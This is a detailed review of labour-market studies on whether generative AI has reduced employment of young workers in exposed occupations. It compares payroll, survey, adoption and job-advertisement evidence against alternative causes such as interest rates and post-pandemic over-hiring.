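Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure hiring and departures separately. They count a hire when a worker appears at a firm that didn't employ them a month earlier, and a departure when a worker disappears. Each rate is the twelve-month total divided by the number of staff at the start. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. A wave of dismissals would have had the opposite effect. The difference is in hiring, where a gap opened after 2022.

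A general hiring slowdown would shrink the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fastest, even if employers treated all ages alike. About a quarter of them turn 26 each year, and few people younger than 22 hold graduate jobs, so the group shrinks unless employers hire. Only about one in fifteen workers aged 35 to 49 ages out each year, and colleagues turning 35 replace them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that a general slowdown could hurt young people in exposed jobs most, since many of them start work only after college. But they find a similar gap between exposed and less exposed jobs in occupations that don't require a degree, and among 18-to-21-year-olds. In those groups, the two kinds of job depend on new hires to a more similar degree, so the gap is harder to explain by a general slowdown.

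Employers adjusted the number of young people they employed much more than they adjusted pay. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay after inflation grew a little more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to exposure. These findings fit poorly with Edlich and Slok's conclusion that companies are using AI to hold pay down. However, ADP's base pay figures leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid jobs that AI affects most. Employers may also be reluctant to lower starting salaries, or may be hiring only the strongest candidates at the old rate.

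### Jobs in which AI does the task

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude to distinguish task substitution from complementary use. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document, or keeps pasting in error messages until the code works. It counts as complementary if the user develops a draft with Claude, asks for an explanation or asks Claude to check their work. Accountants and receptionists are among the occupations with a high share of automation, while chief executives and nurses are among those with a high share of complementary use.

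The researchers then compared employment growth across more than 600 occupations, accounting for both kinds of use and each occupation's overall use of Claude. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew by 9.8 points less where automation was one standard deviation higher (a typical-sized difference between occupations). The effect shrank to 3.6 points at ages 26 to 30 and to almost nothing above 50. More complementary use had no clear effect on the young but was associated with 2.4 points more growth at ages 41 to 49. Newer data on Claude use give similar results.

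This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because task substitution predicts it. There is no obvious reason for the effects of higher interest rates to vary with how people use a chatbot.

However, the classification describes conversations, which can be a poor guide to effects on jobs. A programmer who has Claude write a whole function is automating a task, but may use the time saved to produce more software. A senior lawyer who polishes a brief with Claude's help is using it as a complement, but might otherwise have given the work to a junior. The main data also date from March 2025, after much of the decline, so people may have been handing tasks to Claude because they already had fewer junior colleagues.

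A second test provides weaker evidence. The researchers had an AI model score 7,514 job titles for how much they rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and courses, and on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in jobs that rely on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in jobs that rely on tacit knowledge. But the result for young workers is no longer statistically significant once the researchers allow for how many people in each occupation have degrees, so it is hard to tell whether AI is replacing textbook knowledge or whether graduate jobs have done badly for some other reason.

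### A triple comparison in public data

Nobody outside the ADP project can check its records, so it helps that two New York University researchers looked for the same pattern in public data. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses the government's monthly household survey and its Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which draw on employers' records. The paper was first released in March and revised in November.

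They calculate a triple difference. It starts with how far young people's employment in exposed jobs has fallen behind their employment in other jobs, then subtracts the same gap for older workers:

(young exposed − young other) − (older exposed − older other)

Subtracting the older workers' gap from the young workers' gap removes any decline in exposed jobs that affects all ages, such as one caused by companies moving those jobs abroad. The result still includes anything that affects only young people in exposed jobs, whether or not AI caused it.

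| Change in employment since 2022 (log points) | Household survey | Employers' records |
|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed jobs | +0.2 | −14.3 |
| Young, other jobs | +7.9 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed jobs | +8.6 | +2.3 |
| Older, other jobs | +3.6 | +6.9 |
| Triple difference | −12.7 | −17.8 |

In the household survey, employment of young people in exposed jobs fell 7.7 points behind, while employment of older people in those jobs moved 5.0 points ahead, for a combined gap of 12.7 points, or about 12%. The number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed, so the gap comes entirely from growth in the other groups.

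That near-zero change also has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so the survey is compatible with a fall of about 8%. In the employers' records, employment of young workers in exposed industries fell by about 13% in absolute terms, close to the 11% fall in ADP's data.

The employers' records have a different weakness. They identify a worker's industry but not occupation, so a cleaner at a software company counts as exposed and a programmer at a supermarket may not. The two columns also cover somewhat different ages and dates. The survey compares 22-to-25-year-olds with 30-to-49-year-olds up to September 2026, and the employers' records compare 22-to-24-year-olds with 35-to-44-year-olds up to the end of 2025.

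In the survey, the gap appeared almost entirely after June 2025. It averaged 1.8 points from November 2022 to June 2025 and 12.7 points afterwards. The ADP gap had already reached about 15% by June 2025. But the survey could not reliably have detected an early gap smaller than about 11 points, so the late appearance may be due more to the survey's limited precision than to employers' behaviour.

The survey result also depends on how Meng and Chen combine the data. When they give each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, instead of adding up all workers first, the gap shrinks to 2.0 points and could easily be due to chance. The same change leaves the gap in employers' records at 16 to 20 points. The equal-weight method ignores combinations in which the survey found no young workers, so it may miss some declines. Still, the employers' records support the ADP findings more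 strongly than the survey does.

### Earlier recessions and the role of departures

Meng and Chen made the same calculation for earlier periods, using the industries exposed to AI today. The triple difference was −16.8 around the 2001 recession and −19.3 around the 2008–09 recession, compared with −17.8 now. Generative AI can't have caused the earlier gaps. Young people's employment in these industries seems to suffer when employers become cautious, even without generative AI.

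Older workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 7 or 8 points in the earlier periods, but has recently held steady or grown. The United States also hasn't been in recession this time. Across 30 periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the 2008–09 recession, the triple difference was nearly always between −8.4 and +8.3. AI is a reasonable candidate to explain a recession-sized gap without a recession, and so is a hiring slump that never became a recession. In Denmark, researchers who could observe AI adoption found no matching decline in early-career employment.

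Exposure to AI is also hard to separate from other changes in broad sectors such as finance. When Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the exposure scores among industries in the same sector, a gap at least as large as the real one appeared about 12% of the time. They chose these checks after seeing their main results, which is a further reason for caution.

Their data also complicate the finding that employers are mainly hiring less. Suppose a firm starts a quarter with 100 young workers and hires 10 more. By the end of the quarter, 4 of the new hires and 8 of the original workers have left, so the firm has 98. Counting everyone gives 10 hires and 12 departures, while leaving out the 4 people who came and went gives 6 hires and 8 departures.

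| Contribution to the gap (log points) | All hires and departures | Leaving out jobs that began and ended within a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Hires | −4.6 | −14.8 |
| Departures | −19.1 | −8.9 |
| Total | −23.7 | −23.7 |

(Workers' ageing from one group into another and differences in definitions offset about 6 points of the total.)

Departures account for most of the gap when all short jobs are counted, but hiring does when they are excluded. Excluding them is probably better for judging whether young people can get a lasting job. Still, these data don't support a conclusion as strong as "AI reduces hiring, not job security."

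Meng and Chen also find that, relative to other industries, the hiring rate in exposed industries did not fall proportionally more for young workers than for older ones. An equal proportional slowdown can still reduce employment more among the young. If employers normally hire 60 young and 20 older workers a year for every 100 they employ, cutting both by a tenth means hiring 6 fewer young workers and 2 fewer older ones. Companies in exposed industries may therefore have slowed hiring generally, without singling out young workers.

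The hiring rate understates how many openings young people have lost, because it is the number of hires divided by current staff, and so falls less than hires do when staff is shrinking. By early 2025, hires of 22-to-24-year-olds in exposed industries had fallen by 20 log points relative to other industries, while the hiring rate had fallen by only 6.

### Why payroll and survey estimates differ

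The closest match to the 19% comes from Meng and Chen, who applied almost the same calculation to the household survey. They compared the two most exposed fifths of occupations with the other three and found a gap of about 13%, with a plausible range from 4% to 23%. The ADP figure lies within that range, so the two sources don't contradict each other. The survey is too small to give a precise answer. It covers about 60,000 households a month but includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25, and its estimates for a single occupation often jump by 20% from one month to the next.

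The American Community Survey, a larger annual survey, differs more clearly from the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the two for 2022 to 2024, measuring how much less employment of young workers grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The survey figures below, like ADP's, cover only full-time employees.

| Sector | Share of young workers, ADP | Share of young workers, survey | Gap in ADP (points) | Gap in survey (points) |
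|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | 34% | 22% | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Manufacturing, construction and other goods | 23% | 20% | −3.7 | +5.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | 18% | 21% | −10.9 | −4.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 16% | 24% | −7.4 | +24.5 |
| Leisure and other services | 10% | 14% | −8.0 | −1.5 |
| All | | | −13.2 | −1.9 |

ADP's data has too many young office workers and too few young workers in schools and hospitals, but this explains little of its difference from the survey. Weighting ADP's sectors to match the survey would shrink its gap between exposed and unexposed jobs by only about 2 points. Most of the difference comes from education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs did much better than unexposed ones in the survey but slightly worse in ADP's data.

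Part of this may be an error in the survey. The Census Bureau changed its population weights in 2024 after revising its immigration estimates, and it advises against comparing totals from before and after the change. Counting respondents without weights cuts the odd positive gap in education, health and public administration from 24.5 points to 11.2, and widens the overall gap from 1.9 to 4.2, still far below ADP's 13.2. In professional, information and financial services, where executives most often say that AI is replacing workers, the two sources agree closely.

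The ADP sample has very few firms with fewer than ten employees and none founded after January 2021. A 23-year-old programmer who joins a new start-up instead of a large company is therefore not counted, even though her job is in an exposed occupation. The sample also omits freelancers and firms that closed or changed payroll provider. Employment at the firms in the sample grew by 6.3% over the period, about twice as fast as it did nationally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues get similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample or include part-time workers, but neither check adds employers that never used ADP.

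The household survey includes start-ups, freelancers and people without jobs, so it can show whether young people shut out of exposed occupations are working at all. Most seem to be working. In Meng and Chen's figures, 72.3% of 22-to-25-year-olds had a job in 2022 and 72.0% did between July 2025 and September 2026. Fairlie and Wu also found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. But many young people may not be in the jobs they studied for. Meng and Chen cite New York Fed figures showing that, in the second quarter of 2026, around 42% of recent graduates were in jobs that don't usually require a degree, though they give no earlier figure to show whether that share has risen.

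## Comparing employers that adopted AI with those that did not

If AI is reducing young people's employment in exposed jobs, the reduction should be larger at employers that use AI, but in Denmark it is not. In the United States, junior employment fell about 9% relative to other firms at firms that advertised for people to bring AI into their work, but entry-level employment grew at the firms that spent most on AI tools. Much of this disagreement probably arises because firms that adopt AI differ from those that don't. The best evidence that adoption reduces hiring concerns junior programmers.

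### Why actual use is a better test than exposure

An exposure score applies to a whole occupation, so every accountant gets the same score, even if their employer bans AI. Suppose employment of young accountants falls by 10% while employment of young nurses holds steady. AI could be the cause, but so could anything else that hurts accounting firms. If the fall is 15% at firms that use AI and 5% at firms that don't, AI becomes a much better explanation. If it is 10% at both, AI use probably isn't the reason.

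Hiring can fall sharply at firms that don't adopt AI. In Raymond and Dillon's sample, the average monthly hiring rate at firms that never adopted Copilot fell by a third, from 2.7% to 1.8%, between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that occupation-specific slumps account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022.

But employers choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that also affect hiring, a problem economists call selection. If growing firms adopt first, AI will appear to raise employment even if it has no effect. It will appear to reduce employment if adopters have just been through a hiring boom, as Copilot's had.

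### The Danish study

The most detailed data on adoption come from *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). In late 2024, Statistics Denmark invited 115,000 workers to a survey through the digital mailbox that every Dane has, and about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed it. They worked in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants, customer support specialists, journalists and teachers. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to monthly tax records of pay, hours and occupation through December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. The records also cover colleagues who didn't take part and people who had since left.

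By then, 43% of workplaces encouraged staff to use chatbots and only 6% banned them. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had tried them at work and 7% used them daily. Where employers encouraged their use but did nothing more, 76% had tried them and 18% used them daily. Where employers also provided training and a company chatbot, 93% had tried them and 28% used them daily.

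Humlum and Vestergaard then compared how adopters and non-adopters in the same occupation had changed since November 2022.

| Outcome | Difference found | Largest effect the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings and hours of chatbot users | None | 2% |
| Total hours at workplaces that encourage use | None | 2% |
| Early-career workers' share of jobs at those workplaces | None | A third of a percentage point |

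Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Looking at changes over time was therefore essential, because a comparison of current earnings alone could easily mistake this gap for a benefit of AI. The results also held for daily users, for people who said they saved more than an hour a day, and at workplaces that provided training and a company chatbot.

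Employment has weakened for young workers in several of the same occupations in Denmark as in the United States, including software development, customer support and marketing. In Denmark, early-career workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024, from roughly 8%. It fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Even if all the workplaces that encouraged it had experienced the largest fall consistent with the data, AI would account for 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), just under a quarter of the total.

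That limit of a third of a point, out of 8%, is about 4% of young workers, so encouraging AI use could have reduced their employment by up to 4% without the study detecting it. Meng and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that Danish employers could have converted up to about 35% of the hours that chatbots saved into reductions in young staff. This assumes that people who use chatbots because of their employer save as much time as other users. The Danish results therefore rule out that employers converted all the saved time into job losses, but not that they converted a substantial part of it.

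The comparison also misses anything that affects adopters and non-adopters equally. A marketing agency that bans chatbots may hire fewer juniors because its clients now write their own copy with ChatGPT, or because its owner expects to need fewer people next year. Humlum and Vestergaard list hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as a possible cause of the general decline. They argue that spillovers between employers are small, because adopters would affect their rivals only if the adopters' own employment or pay had changed. They also report that 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. The spillover argument works for competition between employers but doesn't cover anticipation, and the survey included only people with jobs, so it missed those who weren't hired.

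### What changed in the work

Danish employers seem to have absorbed the saved time. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent it on other tasks and about 30% on doing more of the same task, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. (People could give more than one answer.)

Chatbots also created work. About 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots where employers did nothing to promote them, compared with around 17% where employers did. Roughly 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content or ideas, 35% involved checking AI's output or compliance with rules, and 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. Some of this fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect, but not all new work is valuable, and some keeps teachers busy without teaching students more. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had extra work because of AI, largely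 from monitoring and responding to their students' use of it.

Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation. Among those who did, earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than among other employed Danes. People often change occupation because they have found better pay, so this doesn't show that AI raised their earnings.

American job advertisements show signs of similar reorganisation. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) used a language model to list the tasks in each of 9.4 million advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and classify each task by whether generative AI could greatly speed it up. This let them distinguish two ways employers can reduce the AI exposure of the jobs they advertise. A company can shift its hiring, for example by advertising for 10 analysts instead of 20, or redesign the job, for example by still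 advertising for 20 but asking them to meet clients instead of writing reports.

From the third quarter of 2023, shifts in hiring accounted for 52% of the decline in exposure and job redesign for 39%, with the rest due to the two happening together. In senior jobs, shifts in hiring accounted for 71% of the decline. In junior jobs, employers both shifted hiring and redesigned the work. Most studies give each occupation a fixed exposure score, so they miss redesign.

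Wang and colleagues don't know which employers used AI, so they can't tell whether it caused either change. The timing raises some doubt that it did, since AI kept spreading and improving while average exposure fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. A slump in technology hiring followed by a partial recovery could produce the same pattern.

### American firms that advertised for AI specialists

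Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, reach a much less reassuring conclusion than the Danish study. They used LinkedIn profiles to track junior and senior employment at 281,111 American firms. They had no direct record of AI use, so they inferred it from job advertisements. They searched 198.8 million advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model" and found about 603,000 matches. They then used a language model to pick out those seeking someone to bring generative AI into the employer's own work. A firm that had posted at least one such advertisement by March 2025 counts as an adopter. The 10,433 adopters make up 3.7% of the firms but account for 16% of employment in the sample.

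The method seems to identify firms that used more AI. By late 2024, the share of employees' own job descriptions that mentioned generative AI had risen by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms.

In the latest version, from May 2026, junior employment at adopters and other firms followed parallel paths from 2015 to 2022. Junior employment at adopters then fell about 9% behind within six quarters, while their senior employment kept growing. Comparing junior with senior staff at the same firm also gives a gap of about 9%. Among juniors at adopters, employment in highly exposed occupations fell by roughly 7% relative to the least exposed ones. These results are what one would expect if AI were taking over junior work.

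Slower hiring caused the decline. Relative to other firms, adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter, and 1.1 fewer juniors left. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the hiring change as a drop of about 80% from an average of 5.06 hires. That average seems to cover all firms in the sample, most of them much smaller than the adopters. Adopters hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so 4 fewer is closer to a 25% drop than to an 80% one. The smaller figure also fits the employment estimate better. A net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter comes to about 17 over six quarters, or 8% of the roughly 225 juniors at an average adopter.

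The timing is a problem for this study too. Junior employment at adopters began to fall in early 2023, but before then only about 30 firms a month had posted their first advertisement for an AI specialist. By this measure, the decline at most adopters began before they had adopted AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that these firms stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon. If so, the decline should have started before the first advertisement. But when they align firms by the date of that advertisement, the decline starts about two quarters after it, with no sign of one beforehand. The advertisements may be a poor guide to when firms started using AI, as Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge.

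Adopters are also much larger than other firms, averaging 546 employees compared with 108, and 52% of them are in information or professional services, compared with 22% of the others. Comparing firms within the same sector doesn't change the result, but these sectors are broad. Professional services, for example, includes both software consultancies and architects' practices, which fared very differently in 2023.

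### How selection can reverse the answer

Two studies of Copilot reached opposite conclusions about entry-level hiring. According to Meng and Chen's review, Baird and colleagues found that firms adopting Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. Raymond and Dillon found that Copilot made firms hire fewer.

Raymond and Dillon have the better method for establishing cause because they rely on contract reviews that GitHub had scheduled before Copilot existed, so fast-growing firms had no particular reason to be reviewed early. A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than one still waiting for its review. The reviews had no effect on technical hiring before Copilot's launch, and no effect after it on the hiring of non-technical staff such as accountants, which suggests that firms were not simply cutting budgets whenever they reviewed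 a contract.

Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40% at firms that adopted Copilot because of a review. These firms hired as many experienced engineers as before, but their new recruits had about 1.3 more years of experience and were more likely to hold an advanced degree. The firms did not move the work to India, where hiring slowed at least as much as at home. These results apply to large companies in their first year with one tool. Firms that were keen enough to buy Copilot without waiting for a review may have reacted differently.

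The most optimistic study is *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, by Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026). Two of them work for Ramp, which handles companies' card payments and bills, and the third works for the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. They matched payments to AI vendors with employment at 21,559 American firms through February 2026. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three consecutive months.

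Kharazian and colleagues compared firms that adopted AI with similar firms that adopted it later, because firms that never adopted it had been growing more slowly all along. Two-thirds of adopters were light users, spending an average of $2.78 a month per employee, and their employment didn't change noticeably. The other third spent an average of $33.67. Over the two years after adoption, their headcount averaged about 10% more than that of the comparison firms, which had not yet adopted AI, and their entry-level headcount averaged 12% more.

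That comparison is better, but probably still doesn't isolate the effect of AI. The heavy spenders had only 27 employees on average, and the gain was statistically clear only in the information sector. About a third of all adopters had venture-capital backing, compared with a tenth of firms that never adopted. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire people in the same month, and comparing it with start-ups still looking for investors would attribute the effect of the funding to AI. The estimated gain reaches 57% after two years, which is hard to attribute to tools that cost $34 a month per person.

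The paper's measure of AI spending could add to the problem. It divides a firm's AI bill for the first three months after adoption by its headcount before adoption, so a firm that hires quickly after adopting can look like a heavier user than it is. The paper advises young people choosing between similar firms to pick the one that uses AI. That could be good advice even if AI isn't why those firms are growing.

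Employment records also leave out freelancers. According to Kharazian and colleagues, earlier work by Stevens found that firms that had relied heavily on online freelancers later spent less on them and adopted AI more intensively. These firms spent about three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending.

Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used a 2025 European Central Bank survey of about 5,000 euro-area firms. After allowing for size, sales, profits and other differences, firms that used AI were no more or less likely to add staff than firms that didn't. Heavy users were about 4% more likely to add staff, mainly because of small firms and those using AI for research and innovation. Firms that used AI to cut labour costs hired less and laid off more people, but only 15% of AI users gave that as a reason for using it, so the overall average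 doesn't show this pattern. The survey can't show whether heavy users were already growing faster before they adopted AI.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Data through | What counts as adoption | Share adopting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | Workplace encourages chatbots | 43% | No difference in young workers' share of jobs |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | March 2025 | Firm advertised for an AI specialist | 3.7% | Junior employment down 9% |
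| Raymond and Dillon | June 2025 | Firm bought Copilot | 62% | Hiring of junior software engineers down 40% |
| Lebastard and Sondermann | Late 2025 | Employees use AI | About two-thirds | No difference overall; heavy users likelier to add staff |
| Kharazian and colleagues | February 2026 | Firm paid AI vendors for three months | 26% | Entry-level headcount up 12% at heavy users |

Definitions of adoption vary widely. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that the 18% of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI around the end of 2025 accounted for 32% of employment, and that 57% of those firms used it in three or fewer business functions. Many firms that Hosseini and Lichtinger count as non-adopters must therefore use some AI, which would normally make their estimate too small.

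The Danish comparison has a similar weakness. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, 18% of workers used chatbots daily, compared with 7% where employers took no initiative, a difference of only one worker in nine. Even a large effect on each daily user's workload would barely change employment across the workplace. This may be why the Danish study found no effect, though it also found none at the workplaces that did the most to promote chatbots.

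Selection is less of a problem in the Danish study than in Hosseini and Lichtinger's. Within an occupation, the firm characteristics that Humlum and Vestergaard could observe explain only 1.3% of the variation in whether workplaces encourage chatbot use. Workplaces that encourage it therefore look much like those that don't, whereas Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters are five times as large as their non-adopters.

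Differences between the countries probably explain less. Hiring and firing cost about as little in Denmark as in the United States, workers in both countries took up AI at similar rates, and young people's employment fell in both. In Sweden too, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed jobs at the same employers, according to research by Lodefalk and colleagues that Hosseini and Lichtinger cite.

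The mix of jobs may matter more. The Danish study combines software developers with teachers, office clerks and eight other occupations, and its estimates for any single occupation are imprecise. It could easily have missed a fall confined to junior programmers, like the one Raymond and Dillon found.

The studies' different dates explain little of the conflict between their results, because Hosseini and Lichtinger's 9% gap had opened by mid-2024, about six months before the Danish data end. But the dates do limit what any of these studies can show about AI today. The Danish workers were using chatbots, before agents that could complete hours of programming became widespread, and Hosseini and Lichtinger's data end only three months after the Danish data. Kharazian and colleagues have data through February 2026, but their two-year results can only come from firms that adopted AI by early 2024.

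Raymond and Dillon point out that researchers could reuse their method, because software companies also sell newer AI tools through contracts with scheduled reviews. Applying it to firms that bought agents in 2026 would test current AI much better than anything published so far.

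## Separating AI from interest rates, over-hiring and other causes

AI probably didn't start the slump in white-collar and entry-level hiring. Job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI began falling in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, as interest rates rose and the pandemic hiring boom ended. But neither cause easily explains why young workers in those occupations were still falling further behind in 2026. AI is a plausible reason for part of the later decline, particularly since 2024, though nobody has measured that part well.

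### What each explanation predicts

Several possible causes of weak hiring began within a few years of each other, and most affect the same office jobs as AI. Economists can still tell them apart where their expected effects differ by date, job, worker age or country.

| Cause | When hiring should weaken | Jobs hit hardest | Ages | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | From 2023, more as AI improves | Jobs whose tasks AI can do alone | Mostly young | Wherever employers use AI |
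| Higher interest rates | From spring 2022, easing as rates fall | Construction; companies that rely on loans or investors | All, but young most if hiring stops | Most rich countries |
| End of the pandemic hiring boom | From 2022 until staffing is back to normal | Technology and other industries that boomed | All | Wherever the boom happened |
| US tax rules on software research | 2022 to 2025 | Software development | All | United States |
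| Offshoring | Gradually | Jobs people can do from anywhere | All | Losses in rich countries, gains in places such as India |
| Remote work | From 2020, then steady | Jobs people can do from home | Mostly young | Wherever remote work lasted |
| More graduates | Gradually | Jobs that require a degree | Young | Varies |
| Tariffs and uncertainty | Mostly from 2025 | Manufacturing and importing | All | Mostly the United States |

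Comparing countries rules out some of these as the main cause. The economist David Deming notes in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that by the time ChatGPT appeared, juniors' share of new hires had already fallen by about 5 percentage points since 2019 in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. An American tax rule can't explain the fall in the other three countries. The fall also happened before employers were using generative AI, so AI can't explain it either.

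Interest rates are harder to test this way because most rich countries raised theirs in 2022. Japan kept its rate near zero until 2024, but its shortage of young workers would complicate any comparison.

### The case for interest rates

In March 2022, the US Federal Reserve began its steepest series of interest rate increases in four decades. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and investors less patient with companies that lose money, so employers hire less.

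Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that this explains the young-worker gap better than AI does. They analysed more than 238 million American job advertisements and found that advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022. Employment fell later because a company that stops hiring shrinks only as people leave.

They also argue that companies couldn't have replaced people with AI so quickly. Almost half of the fall in employment of young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only started letting companies build ChatGPT's model into their own software that March, and it didn't launch a version with corporate security until August. Even at the end of 2023, fewer than 6% of large American businesses were using AI to produce goods or services.

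This is strong evidence that AI didn't cause the early part of the decline, but we can infer little from it about what happened after 2023. Iscenko and Curto Millet work for Google, which sells AI and benefits if the public doesn't blame AI for lost jobs. However, other researchers have found similar timing in different data.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses records of people claiming unemployment benefits from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each broad group of occupations would be claiming. This risk is typically 20% to 80% lower in AI-exposed jobs than in unexposed ones. The difference began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 onwards.

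In a simple before-and-after comparison, jobs exposed to AI appeared to do much worse after ChatGPT's release. Once Frank and colleagues allowed the Fed's interest rate to affect exposed jobs differently from others, the apparent effect of ChatGPT was no longer statistically significant. This does not settle the question, because interest rates and AI use were both low before 2022 and higher afterwards, which leaves essentially one episode from which to separate their effects. The study also uses benefit claims, which mainly reflect layoffs, whereas AI seems to reduce employment mainly by reducing hiring.

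Frank and colleagues studied early careers using more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates from 2021 and 2022 had less success than earlier classes in getting the jobs most exposed to AI, and their difficulties began before ChatGPT's release. They also had less success getting well-paid jobs in general, which suggests a broader problem than AI.

### The Stanford authors' reply

Brynjolfsson and colleagues answered the critics in February 2026, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. Using an existing estimate of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates, they found that AI-exposed jobs are less sensitive than others on average. Construction, for example, depends heavily on interest rates but has little exposure to AI. When they split occupations into two halves by rate sensitivity, young workers in the most AI-exposed jobs did worse than average in both.

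Their August 2026 revision added more checks. The table gives the fall in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026. Each row compares occupations that are similar in the listed respect.

| Similar in | Relative fall (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8 |
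| Remote work | 15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | 8.0 | ±11 |

Allowing for interest rates makes almost no difference to the results, but that finding depends on how well rate sensitivity is measured. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects effects on goods-producing industries. It may therefore miss how much higher rates hurt office employers in 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that about 38% of workers in the most AI-exposed fifth are in information, finance and professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. They regard these sectors as among the most sensitive to borrowing costs.

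*You're (not) Hired* (2026), by Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau, gives an estimate that doesn't rely on that measure. Using employers' records, Tucker found that employment of 22-to-24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. He calculates that monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline, or about 3 of those 12 points. This could be too low, because his method counts only unexpected policy changes, and much of the 2022 increase in interest rates was a predictable response to inflation.

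Tucker also found that hiring of young workers dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release. This timing seems to support AI as the cause, but it is open to Iscenko and Curto Millet's objection that employers had barely begun to use AI by then.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared jobs within the same firm, the decline for exposed young workers became statistically significant only in 2024, so they accept that other factors probably caused at least some of the earlier fall. SIEPR considers a direct effect of AI more plausible from 2024 because companies were using it more by then and the models were much better. But the evidence for a 2024 start has weakened since February, because the August revision roughly halved the within-firm estimate for the most exposed jobs.

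Evidence from job advertisements since then is mixed. In September 2026 the Dallas Fed reported that Texas firms more exposed to AI had cut their advertisements by 5% to 6% by mid-2024 and by 8% to 9% by early 2026. The decline kept growing after interest rates peaked, which fits AI better than monetary policy. But *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Audoly, Guerin and Topa, 2026) found little sign of a separate AI effect in national advertisements. Iscenko and Curto Millet also found that advertisements for junior and senior staff in the most exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, although AI should have reduced junior ones more.

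### What an event-study graph shows about earlier trends

An event-study graph plots the difference between two groups month by month, before and after an event. If exposed and unexposed jobs had been moving in parallel before November 2022, the line would be flat until then.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues drew this graph for young workers from 2018 onwards, using the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, the line was far from flat.

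| Date | Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed (points, 2018–19 = 0) |
|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | +13 |
| November 2022 | about 0 |
| June 2026 | −17 |

Exposed jobs held up much better early in the pandemic because many people could do them from home, but they had lost that advantage by the time ChatGPT appeared. Of the 30-point fall from the 2020 peak, 13 points came before ChatGPT.

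Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal should have ended when the line got back to zero, but it kept falling for more than three years. That is a good reason to think something besides the end of the pandemic boom contributed. However, the line fell 13 points in the roughly 29 months before ChatGPT's release and 17 points in the 43 months after, or about 0.4 points a month in both periods, so the decline did not speed up on average.

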